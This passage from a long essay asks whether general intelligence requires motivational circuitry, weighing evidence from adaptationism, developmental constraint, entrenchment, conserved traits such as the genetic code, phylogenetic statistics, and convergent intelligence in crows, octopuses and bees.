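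An empirical adaptationist has a good case that vertebrates need motivational circuitry. In the short run, a population can be stuck with a poor design because the right mutations have not occurred, or because a useful gene has harmful side effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the standard reply is that new mutations remove such obstacles over time. Vertebrates have had half a billion years, during which they have moved onto land and into the air, and some have lost their legs or their eyes. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a lineage that could manage with less of it would benefit. If a vertebrate could do without motivational circuitry, some lineage would probably have lost it by now, and biologists know of none that has. Evolution can also alter the circuitry, since many of its details have changed while the core arrangement has stayed in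 place.

This argument is fairly persuasive about vertebrates, but it cannot be extended much further, because empirical adaptationists claim only that traits are locally optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a locally optimal trait is better than any alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism. An intelligent machine differs so much from a vertebrate that it would count as a redefinition, so the argument does not apply to it.

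Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* shows that selection can explain why a trait evolved instead of other available variants. It cannot explain why the trait evolved instead of variants that never arose, because those never competed. Selection may have eliminated generally intelligent animals without motivational circuitry, or such animals may never have existed.

It is also unclear how widely empirical adaptationism holds, even for ordinary traits. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing it one trait at a time, by checking whether a model that contains only natural selection predicts the trait as well as a fuller model does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they searched the literature extensively and found only four published analyses with everything the test requires.

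### What a constraint theorist would conclude

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the best-known attack on adaptationism, Gould and Lewontin argue that biologists are wrong to take a trait's present use as the reason it exists. They compare this to a mistake a visitor might make at St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Putting a dome on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. Artists filled the spandrels at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them.

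They also describe cases in which selection favored a trait, but a population's history determined which of several equally good forms of it evolved. The West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always evolves a white, thick, squat shell on windy, rocky coasts. The snails have at least two ways of becoming white, two of thickening the shell and three of making it squat, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. A biologist who saw only one island might conclude that such a shell can develop in only one way.

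Constraint theorists explain a trait's persistence by the limits on what can arise or survive. Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, shows that "constraint" has two meanings. Adaptationists usually mean a constraint on adaptation, which keeps an organism from reaching a better design. Developmental biologists usually mean a constraint on form, which limits the shapes an embryo can produce, whether or not the shapes it can't produce would be better.

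Amundson illustrates constraints on form with a thought experiment by the biologist Pere Alberch. Alberch imagined plotting every animal on a chart by two measurements of its shape. The animals would fall into clusters with empty space between them. The animals in one cluster would then breed for many generations, with as many mutations and as little natural selection as possible. Their descendants would fill the empty space if selection had kept it empty, but would leave most of it empty if embryos cannot produce the missing shapes. Alberch expected the second result. A similar chart of vertebrate brains would have a gap where brains without basal ganglia might have been, and conservation alone does not show whether selection removed such brains or embryos cannot produce them.

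In a real example, plant leaves often spiral around the stem in patterns that match the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two). A plant might fit five leaves into three turns of the stem before a leaf sits directly above an earlier one. Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, thought that these patterns kept leaves out of one another's shade, because as the numbers in the pattern rise, the angle between successive leaves approaches about 137.5 degrees, at which no leaf sits exactly above another. D'Arcy Thompson objected that the most common patterns are the low-numbered ones, in which leaves often overlap, and that infinitely many other angles would avoid overlap just as well.

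In 1977, Graeme Mitchison showed that the Fibonacci spirals in leaf arrangements could follow from the way stems grow. The spirals form if the growing tip and existing leaves release a substance that prevents new leaves from forming nearby, and each new leaf appears at the first spot where the substance is weak enough. Karl Niklas later used computer simulations to show that some patterns catch less light than others, but that a plant can compensate by changing the tilt or spacing of its leaves. The pattern is therefore widespread and stable even though it isn't the best arrangement, and plants with a worse version of it survive.

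A constraint theorist would similarly argue that motivational circuitry persists because vertebrates have no easy way to build a brain without it. Gould and Lewontin note that the early stages of development are remarkably resistant to change in complex animals, because an early error upsets everything that follows. The circuitry is at least as old as the last common ancestor of lampreys and humans, so everything vertebrate brains have gained since, including the mammalian cortex, evolved in animals that already had it. On this view, the circuitry's age is weak evidence of how it would compare with a different design.

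Adaptationists and constraint theorists disagree less about the facts than this suggests. In *Sameness, novelty, and nominal kinds*, Haig (2014) observes that both accept that purifying selection maintains conserved features. Many adaptationists see this as a sign of selection's power, since it preserves a structure despite constant mutation. Many constraint theorists notice the absence of positive selection and infer that something limits what can evolve. Haig, an adaptationist, thinks both descriptions are correct. The genes behind a developmental constraint do mutate, but animals with altered versions fail to survive or reproduce, so old features become part of the environment in which new ones are selected.

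If the adaptationists are right, motivational circuitry is the best design vertebrates could have evolved, and if the constraint theorists are right, it may be the only one. Neither conclusion applies to designs that vertebrates could not have evolved, so the dispute matters little to whether general intelligence needs goals.

### How a trait becomes hard to lose

A trait is entrenched when so many other traits depend on it that changing it usually does harm. The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "burden". *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) measures a part's entrenchment by how many other parts it affects, directly or indirectly. In the paper's simplest models, the chance that a change to the part will be an improvement falls exponentially as that number grows.

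Suppose *k* traits depend on one central trait, and a mutation in the central trait has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each of them, independently of the rest. Each dependent trait then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, so the chance that all of them survive is 0.95^*k*.

| Dependent traits (*k*) | Chance that a change breaks none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6%, or about 1 in 170 |
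| 500 | About 1 in 140 billion |

This calculation does not include how well the central trait works, so a mediocre design is as well protected as a brilliant one if the same number of traits depend on it. A trait can become protected even if it was not useful at first. Sterner and colleagues give the example of a mutation that spreads through a population by chance and becomes essential only later, when a change in the environment makes a protein's stability depend on it.

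An adaptationist could reply that evolution can overcome odds of 1 in 170 in half a billion years. According to Gould and Lewontin, a new mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, because most new mutations disappear by chance. With an advantage of 5 per cent, that is 1 in 10. So if a single mutation could improve the central trait, and 100 other traits depended on that trait, about 1 in 1,700 such mutations would spread without damaging the others. A large population could produce enough mutations for one to succeed, but almost certainly not if 500 traits depended on the central one. A better design might also require several mutations at once, each harmful on its own, which would make the odds much worse. How entrenched motivational circuitry is therefore depends on how many traits rely on it and how easily changes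 to it disrupt them, and nobody has measured either.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the effect of entrenchment in computer simulations. They were responding to the theorist Stuart Kauffman, who had simulated populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. Kauffman chose one wiring diagram arbitrarily as the ideal and treated every correct connection as equally valuable. After 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, the networks had lost about 45 per cent of their correct connections, apparently at random. Wimsatt and Schank changed one assumption, so that losing a connection did more harm the more genes lay downstream of it. The networks still lost about half of their correct connections, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes downstream. Since the ideal diagram was arbitrary, the surviving connections lasted because losing them did more harm, not because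 they were inherently better.

Real organisms have ways around entrenchment. Gene duplication leaves a spare copy free to change, and a body made of fairly separate modules limits how far damage spreads. Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge that their models do not deal adequately with these complications, and that early development has changed more in amphibians than simple versions of the theory predict. A highly entrenched trait is therefore very likely, but not certain, to persist.

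### Conserved parts that help other parts change

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) argue in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* that conservation has also made animals easier to modify, even though entrenchment makes it sound like a burden. They start from the fact that most animal genes are very old. About 79 per cent of mouse genes have sequences older than the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Mice share 23 per cent of their genes with bacteria and similar cells, another 29 per cent with organisms such as fungi and plants, and another 27 per cent with animals outside the chordates, the group that contains the vertebrates. Actin, a protein that helps cells keep their shape and move, is 91 per cent identical in yeast and humans.

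Gerhart and Kirschner attribute the persistence of these sequences to purifying selection, since most changes to a protein's working surfaces do damage. But the conserved processes also have a property they call weak linkage. Each process can produce a complicated result by itself but normally inhibits itself, so the signal that triggers it can be very simple because it only has to lift the inhibition. Evolution can then attach a new signal to an old process without redesigning either, and new anatomy comes mostly from using old processes at different times and in different places.

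The basal ganglia similarly start a movement by lifting the inhibition on a brainstem centre. This is only an analogy, but it suggests how vertebrates could have added new behaviours without replacing the system that chooses between them. If so, the circuitry has lasted partly because it rarely prevented new behaviours from evolving.

In an interview with Sridhar (2025), in *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998*, Kirschner stood by the theory and called it his and Gerhart's most important contribution to the overlap of biochemistry and evolution, though he said population geneticists typically found it correct but beside the point. The theory offers a reason to think that motivational circuitry is valuable to an evolving lineage. Unlike a machine, which engineers can switch off and rebuild, a lineage has to remain alive and fertile at every stage of its redesign, so it benefits from a core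 that can stay the same while other things change.

### Three conserved traits that researchers have tested

We can judge whether a trait's long conservation shows that it is necessary by looking at better-understood traits that are at least as well conserved as motivational circuitry.

Almost all mammals, including giraffes, whales and mice, have exactly seven neck vertebrae. A neck doesn't require seven, since the number varies widely among birds and a swan has more than twenty. It also seems unlikely that seven is the best number for both a giraffe and a whale. To find out why mammals have kept this number, the biologist Frietson Galis and colleagues examined X-rays of human foetuses and infants that had died, along with existing records of infants and adults. They reported in 2006 that changes in the number were extremely common, but that almost everyone who had them died before reaching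 reproductive age.

The vertebrae themselves probably did not cause the deaths. Changes to them tended to occur with major abnormalities elsewhere in the body, probably because the same early stage of development affects both. This is purifying selection on an entrenched trait, in which selection keeps removing the alternatives that mutations produce. It provides almost no evidence about whether seven is a good number. A few mammals do differ, including manatees, which have six neck vertebrae, and sloths, which have between five and ten, depending on the species. Galis has suggested that their slow metabolism makes the side effects less dangerous.

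Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which is probably more than three billion years old. Cells read DNA in three-letter units called codons, and each of the 64 codons either specifies an amino acid, the building block of proteins, or marks the end of a protein. Francis Crick proposed in 1968 that the code might be a "frozen accident". Once cells contained many proteins, changing the meaning of one codon would have altered many of them at once, so even an arbitrary code would have been preserved.

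The code has changed slightly in nature, for example in mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy) and in some yeasts. Engineers have made larger changes. In 2025, Wesley Robertson and colleagues at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reported a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that uses only 57 codons. They replaced every known occurrence of the other seven with codons of the same meaning, which took more than 101,000 changes to the genome. The bacteria survive but grow much more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*. In the same year, Michael Grome and colleagues at Yale reported a strain with one stop codon instead of three. They reassigned the other two so that the cell could build proteins with amino acids outside the usual twenty.

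These experiments show that the full set of 64 codons was not necessary, despite its age. They do not show that life could do without a genetic code, because the bacteria still use three-letter codons and the usual machinery for making proteins. The engineers could plan thousands of changes together and repair the strain when a stage went wrong, whereas in evolution every intermediate stage has to survive. The code shows that a trait can be partly replaceable even when it is deeply entrenched and very good. When Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives in 1998, only one was better, by their measure, at limiting the damage from errors.

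In 2004, Gill Bejerano and colleagues reported 481 "ultraconserved" stretches of DNA, each at least 200 letters long and identical in humans, mice and rats. Later work on human genetic variation indicated that purifying selection, rather than an unusually low mutation rate, was keeping them the same. Nadav Ahituv and colleagues deleted four of these stretches from mice, one at a time, choosing ones close to important genes. They reported in 2007 that the mice were viable and fertile, with no obvious abnormalities, although it had seemed likely that an animal would die without these stretches.

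In 2018, Diane Dickel and colleagues deleted ultraconserved stretches of mouse DNA near *Arx*, a gene essential for brain development. These mice also survived and bred, but nearly all the deletions caused problems with growth or the nervous system, including missing neurons and malformed brain structures. A laboratory mouse with plenty of food and no predators can live with defects that might make it less likely to survive or breed in the wild.

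Purifying selection can remove variants that are only slightly harmful. Gould and Lewontin explain that chance tends to overwhelm selection when the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is about one or less. In a population of 100,000, a disadvantage of one part in a thousand gives a product of 100, so selection would reliably remove the variant, although no experiment on a few dozen mice would detect the difference. Conservation may therefore mean only that animals without a trait do slightly worse on average. Valentina Snetkova and colleagues introduced mutations into 23 ultraconserved stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and reported in 2021 that 19 still worked. Nobody has fully explained why evolution preserved these sequences so exactly.

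### What kind of necessity conservation supports

In all three cases, conservation indicated that changing the trait does harm, but the harm ranged from early death to defects that researchers at first missed. Motivational circuitry is elaborate, and whole groups of animals have kept it through enormous changes in their bodies. The usual inference from such a pattern is local necessity, meaning that vertebrates are built around the circuitry and cannot do without it. That is still an inference, and observing animals whose motivation has failed shows more directly what they need it for.

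Showing that a trait is necessary in general would require more, because a system can need a job done without needing the part that usually does it. Haig gives the example of the lens of the eye, which needs a protein that stays clear and dissolved at high concentration throughout the animal's life. Various vertebrates have adapted different enzymes for this, all of which originally did other work. The platypus uses one form of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, while crocodiles and birds use another. Lenses therefore need a clear, stable protein, but not any particular one of these enzymes. Similarly, perhaps every intelligent system needs something to determine which problems it works on. In vertebrates, motivational circuitry does much of that job, but this doesn't show that nothing else could do it, or that the system has to do it for itself.

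A change in an organism's way of life can also remove its need for a trait. Most bacteria have a two-protein signalling system that detects conditions outside the cell and adjusts the cell's behaviour. Many species use it to steer towards or away from chemicals, so its function is distantly similar to that of motivational circuitry. The system is found in almost every bacterial lineage examined, but Sterner and colleagues note exceptions among bacteria that can live only inside other organisms, such as *Mycoplasma*. These bacteria have less to respond to because their environment is much more stable. Sterner and colleagues therefore suggest that a claim about conserved function may have to state the conditions under which selection preserves the trait. For motivational circuitry, those conditions include the need to find food, escape predators and reproduce. A computer program doesn't have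 to do any of these things, so the circuitry's long history is weak evidence about what such a program would need.

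## How many independent cases do animals provide?

More than 70,000 living species of vertebrates have motivational circuitry, and biologists know of none that has lost it. These species all inherited the circuitry from a common ancestor, so the number of independent tests of whether an intelligent animal can do without it is far smaller than the number of species.

### Why relatives are not separate observations

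Biologists often plot two traits, such as brain size and body size, for many species and look for a correlation. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) showed that this method can find a correlation between unrelated traits when it treats every species as an independent data point. He imagined two groups of 20 closely related species, with two traits that changed randomly and independently along the branches of the family tree. The groups had separated long ago, so their traits had drifted apart and the species formed two clusters on the graph.

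A standard test on all 40 species found a significant relationship between the traits, but there was none within either cluster. The test had in effect fitted a line through two points, which is always possible. Felsenstein said the graph had closer to 3 independent points than 40.

Sampling species at random does not make them independent cases. If two species each split into 100 nearly identical descendants, a biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random still has, in effect, only two independent cases.

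Felsenstein's remedy was to compare changes instead of species. The difference between two sister species depends only on what has happened since they split, so differences between separate pairs of sisters are independent. If the sister with the bigger body also has the bigger brain in many pairs, each pair adds evidence that the two traits are linked. A family tree of *n* species provides *n* − 1 such comparisons. For the presence of motivational circuitry, every comparison gives a difference of zero, because both sides always have the circuitry.

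One exception may be traits that respond so quickly to current natural selection that ancestry leaves no mark on them. Each species would then be roughly an independent test, since each could have lost the trait but kept it. Felsenstein doubted that traits often respond this quickly, and an entrenched trait is especially unlikely to.

### When a trait arose only once

In 2015, Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn pointed out that the methods biologists had developed since Felsenstein's paper still fail when a trait has a single origin. For example, all mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have a chain of three small bones in the middle ear. The most widely used statistical test finds a highly significant connection between these two traits. Darwin had warned against concluding from such a pattern that one trait depends on the other, so Maddison and FitzJohn called it "Darwin's scenario".

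Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) worked out why in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*. Suppose the branches of the family tree have a total length *T*, and both traits arose once, on the same branch of length *t*. If the traits are unrelated, the probability that both arose on that branch is (*t*/*T*)². If one trait always brings the other with it, the probability is *t*/*T*, because only one origin had to fall there. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of *T*/*t* in favour of a connection.

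A branch that makes up a hundredth of the tree therefore gives odds of 100 to 1. A biologist who adds enough species to make the tree ten times as long gets odds of 1,000 to 1 without observing a new origin of either trait.

Uyeda and colleagues think the result has some basis, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for two unrelated traits to arise on the same branch and for no descendant ever to lose either. But the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the traits without knowing which species had them. In practice, people tend to notice traits that set a group apart, and anyone who looks for such traits will find many unrelated ones that coincide.

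They also ask which organisms the conclusion should cover. Among living animals, milk and the ear bones always occur together, and we don't need statistics to establish that. But mammals are "a very poor data sample" for conclusions about hypothetical organisms that might evolve one without the other. An artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical organism of this kind.

The history of vertebrates resembles a second pattern that Maddison and FitzJohn described, the "unreplicated burst", in which one trait arises once and another is then repeatedly gained and lost within the group that has the first. Vertebrates acquired their motivational circuitry once, and marked intelligence later evolved in apes, elephants and crows, among others. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, simulated 100 data sets with this pattern. On average,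 the model in which the two traits depend on each other received 99.96 per cent of the statistical support.

Boyko and Beaulieu attribute false correlations between traits to the choice of models. Researchers usually compare a model in which the traits depend on each other with one in which the traits change at constant rates across the whole tree, so any unexplained burst of change looks like dependence. When Boyko and Beaulieu added models in which the rates vary for some unrecorded reason, support for false correlations fell sharply.

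That remedy is limited when a combination of traits never occurs, such as intelligence without motivational circuitry. The data then contain no information about how easily animals could enter or leave that state, and a better statistical method cannot supply it. When Boyko and Beaulieu removed the unobserved combinations from their models, the dependent and independent versions became the same model.

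### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Here the first hypothesis is that intelligence requires motivational circuitry, the second is that it does not, and the observation is that every intelligent lineage has the circuitry.

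If intelligence requires the circuitry, every intelligent lineage is certain to have it. If it does not, each lineage may still have the circuitry for some other reason, with probability *q*. The probability that *n* independent lineages all have it is then *q*^*n*, and the likelihood ratio is 1/*q*^*n*. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption | *n* | *q* | Evidence that intelligence requires the circuitry |
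|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 species each keep or lose it on the toss of a coin | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2^1000 to 1, or about 10^301 to 1 |
| 1,000 species inherit it, and losing it is nearly always fatal for other reasons | 1,000 | 0.999999 | 1.001 to 1 |
| Three lineages evolve it separately, at even odds | 3 | 0.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Three lineages evolve it separately, but almost any animal needs it to find food | 3 | 0.95 | 1.17 to 1 |

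In the second row, a surviving species has only a one-in-a-million chance of lacking the circuitry, whether or not intelligence depends on it. Both hypotheses therefore predict that a thousand species would almost certainly all keep it, so the fact that they do is almost no evidence for either. The common ancestor might have failed to acquire the circuitry. If the odds of that were even, its success would favor the hypothesis that intelligence depends on the circuitry by 2 to 1, and it would count as one case however many descendants the ancestor has.

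The strength of the evidence depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is 0.95, it takes 45 separate origins to reach 10 to 1, and if *q* is 0.99, it takes 230. Even a generous count of the times animals have evolved intelligence falls well short of that.

### Crows and apes

Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) list this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* among the evidence that complex learning and tool use evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 300 million years ago. Most of its other descendants show no comparable ability, so crows and apes probably evolved their intelligence separately.

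How independently birds and mammals evolved intelligence depends partly on what they inherited from their common ancestor. In the mammalian cortex, one type of neuron receives sensory signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain. Birds lack a neocortex, but their pallium contains circuits with the same three stages. Neuroanatomists have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited this arrangement or evolved it separately.

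Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 provided new evidence. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They injected embryos of different ages with a substance that cells take up when they copy their DNA, which marks the neurons born around that time. From this they reconstructed the order in which the parts of the circuit form.

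In the main sensory circuit of the chick, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are among the first to form, whereas in the mouse, other cortical neurons form before them. The chick circuit also grows from a lower part of the embryonic pallium than the mouse cortex does. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops like the chick's.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in individual cells. The inhibitory neurons matched well between chick and mouse, but the excitatory neurons, which form the circuit's three stages, mostly did not. Of the early-born excitatory types in the chick, only one clearly resembled any in the mouse. In a mathematical model, the two ways of building the circuit still led to similar patterns of spontaneous activity. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved their sensory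 circuits separately, under similar functional demands.

The other two papers agree on much of the data. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues also found that birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with other land vertebrates, while many excitatory types have diverged. But neurons in one region of the bird brain, the mesopallium, resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and in the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath it. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and also reports similarities between birds and mammals.

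The disagreement is largely about what counts as homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues require that homologous cells develop from the same part of the embryo through the same steps, and they class cells that merely end up with similar gene activity as convergent. Others give more weight to the mature cell. In the doctoral thesis *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, Zaremba (2025) treats the claustrum-like neurons of birds as homologous to their mammalian counterparts. More data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides would interpret it differently.

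All of this concerns the pallium, and mostly its sensory areas. Birds and mammals both inherited the motivational circuitry underneath from early vertebrates. In *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders*, Loonen describes the amygdala and the lower part of the basal ganglia as reasonably similar in the two groups, with larger anatomical differences in the upper part of the basal ganglia. Loonen found no studies that compare the two groups' microscopic anatomy one to one.

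Crows and apes may have evolved intelligence independently, but they inherited their motivational circuitry from a common vertebrate ancestor, so they count as only one case of it. Betty is good evidence that intelligence can evolve again from a modest starting point, but she is almost no evidence that intelligence needs motivation, because her ancestors had motivation for hundreds of millions of years before any of them were intelligent. The same is true of elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago.

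### Why octopuses are a stronger test

The octopus line separated from ours before vertebrates existed. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Earthworms and insects also descend from it. Octopuses later evolved about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember, communicate visually and use tools, and some carry coconut shells across the sea floor to use as shelter.

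Octopuses are clearly motivated when they hunt, and a few experiments reveal more about their motivation. In 1977, Jerome Wodinsky studied female octopuses guarding their eggs. They normally eat less and less, and die after the eggs hatch. When Wodinsky removed their optic glands, a pair of small hormone-producing glands near the eyes, the females abandoned their eggs, began eating again and lived much longer. In 2021, Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had experienced a painful injection and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic for it. In the same year, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, would ignore available food and wait, in some cases for about two minutes, for food they liked better. Their waiting seems to be a choice guided by an expected outcome, although this test is less strict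 than the one with the rat and the lever.

Octopuses share some of their brain chemistry with people, including dopamine and serotonin. Tal Shomrat and colleagues reported in 2010 that serotonin strengthens signalling in the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain that is important for learning, and helps to make lasting changes there. In 2018, Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave octopuses MDMA, a drug that raises serotonin levels in people and makes them more sociable. The octopuses spent more time near another octopus, but only a handful of animals took part.

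The common ancestor probably already used these chemicals, so octopuses and vertebrates are not independent in every respect. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom note that humans, octopuses and flies have eyes of very different designs, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and a regulatory gene, *PAX6*, that their common ancestor already had. In a set of slides, Shulman raises the possibility that the ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend, which would have helped both octopuses and apes evolve intelligence.

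The circuits may have evolved independently in vertebrates and octopuses. Most of the cell families in the vertebrate forebrain seem to have arisen after vertebrates split from amphioxus, long after the octopus lineage had branched off. Nobody has shown that any part of an octopus's brain descends from the same structure as the basal ganglia. But if the basal ganglia and the insect central complex are homologous, which is unproven, octopuses may have inherited a version of that circuit too, and the number of independent cases would shrink again.

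Octopuses have no hypothalamus or basal ganglia in the vertebrate sense, so they show that an animal can reach their level of intelligence without the circuitry that runs from lampreys to humans. The argument therefore has to rest on a broader claim, that intelligence requires some motivational system, whatever its design. Octopuses support that claim by adding a second case to vertebrates. Insects may be a third, if bees are intelligent enough to qualify and if their motivational system evolved separately. If each lineage had an even chance of evolving a motivational system when intelligence didn't require one, the evidence would favor the broader claim by between 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, depending on whether insects qualify.

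### Does convergence reveal a requirement?

Even odds may be the wrong figure, however. Some writers think a few independent cases can reveal a great deal. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution arrives at the same solutions so often that there must be only a limited number that work, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell gives less weight to similarities between lineages that modified the same inherited machinery, as crows and apes did. But he thinks vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved complex eyes, and brains that use them to guide action, separately enough to suggest a general pattern in how life evolves.

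Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies separately. We can infer that anything that has to swim fast needs a similar shape, and the inference holds even for torpedoes, which did not evolve. By similar reasoning, if every lineage that became intelligent did so with a motivational system, perhaps machines need one too.

But the inference only works if we know which shared property the trait serves. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs also both breathe air, but we know that breathing air doesn't require a streamlined body because cows do it without one. No animal lets us separate intelligence from survival in this way, because natural selection shaped the ancestors of every intelligent animal to survive and reproduce. If survival requires motivation, then vertebrates, octopuses and bees would all be motivated even if intelligence didn't require it.

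Survival probably does require a motivational system. Even tiny worms get hungry, and lampreys have most of the vertebrate circuitry though they are not known for their intelligence. Barron and colleagues point out that an animal usually has several possible responses to the same stimulus, and that the best one depends on its physiological state, the time of day and the season. Any animal that moves around in search of food has this problem, however limited its intelligence. So *q*, the probability that an intelligent animal would have a motivational system anyway, is probably close to 1, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1 as well.

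The argument from convergence would also show that general intelligence needs a metabolism, since crows, apes, octopuses and bees all digest food and release energy from it inside their cells. But Shulman and Bostrom mention the cell's energy system as something that engineers can bypass, since computers run on electricity. A defender can answer, surely correctly, that motivation has more to do with thinking than metabolism does. However, that answer depends on an account of what motivation contributes to thinking, which counting lineages does not provide.

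The defender has a stronger case based on represented goals than on drives, because hunger occurs throughout the animal kingdom but choosing an action for its represented outcome may not. If simple animals lack that ability and intelligent animals in several lineages have it, then *q* is well below 1 and each lineage is stronger evidence. Checking this would require strict tests of goal-directed action in octopuses, bees and a range of less intelligent animals. Even if the tests found this pattern, survival could explain some of it, since an animal that has to feed itself in a changing world would benefit from anticipating outcomes.

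Comparisons between species have trouble separating such explanations in principle. Uyeda and colleagues give an invented example about birds, in which large bodies make a species less abundant and migration makes it more abundant. If large bodies also lead species to migrate, the two effects roughly cancel, and selection for larger birds would hardly change their numbers. If migration leads to large bodies instead, selection for larger birds would make them scarcer. Both arrangements can produce the same data, so a biologist has to decide which is more plausible before choosing an analysis. Uyeda, Bone and colleagues (2021) say that observations of evolution over millions of years cannot definitively prove that one trait causes another. Experiments can do more, and the closest thing to an experiment on this question is the study of animals and people whose motivation has failed.

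### What evolved observers were bound to find

A further problem is an observation selection effect. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom reply that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because it could not exist otherwise.

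Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some relevant group. The self-indication assumption is that they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

A coin toss shows the difference. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, this was certain given heads and had a 1 per cent chance given tails, so the probability of heads is now 100 in 101. Under the self-indication assumption, you should have started out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as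 many people, so learning that your room is one of the first ten brings the odds back to even.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the second principle counts overwhelmingly against the idea that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, there would be far fewer observers like us. Under self-sampling alone, the existence of humans shows very little about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so convergent evolution becomes valuable evidence. The selection effect guarantees intelligence only in the observers' own line of descent, not in octopuses or crows, so the abilities of those animals are evidence that complex learning and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve.

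Convergence does not avoid this problem when the question is about goals. Evolved observers will find that their own ancestors and the other clever animals on their planet are motivated, because all of them had to eat and breed. They would find this whether goal-free intelligence is impossible or is possible but was never produced by natural selection. If evolution produces motivated animals either way, both hypotheses predict about the same number of evolved observers in our position, so the choice between the two principles makes little difference here.

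The count may also be lower than two or three, because the argument is about general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopuses and crows may think in ways that could not be scaled up to human breadth, much as a chess program cannot simply be extended to other subjects. No living lineage but ours has clearly reached the human level. That might be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it tends to keep others out of the niche. Either way, there is only one case to count. Even if general intelligence that didn't need goals had only a 50% chance of evolving with them, one case would favor the view that it needs them by no more than 2 to 1.

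## Can the brain's learning be separated from its motivation?

Every intelligent animal also has to survive, so comparing lineages cannot show whether motivational circuitry serves intelligence or survival. Studying how a single brain is organized may be more informative. If one part learns and another supplies the motivation, engineers could perhaps copy the first and leave out the second.

Motivation might be separable from learning in two ways. Engineers might be able to replace a brain's motivation with a different one, or they might be able to remove it altogether and still have the learning part work. General intelligence doesn't need goals if motivation can be removed, but it may still need goals of some kind if motivation can only be replaced.

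### Hawkins's map

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist at the company Numenta, makes the best-known case that the learning part of the brain has no motivation. He studies the neocortex, which he says makes up about 75 per cent of the human brain. In *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He compares this model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people work out the view from one side or how far the garage is from the swimming pool before anyone builds the house.

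In his theory, the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns. Each column learns its own models of objects, and the columns reach a shared conclusion by a kind of voting. They make predictions from their models and correct the models when the predictions fail. For example, someone opening a bottle expects the cap to turn a certain way, and if it turns the other way, the surprise reveals an error in the model.

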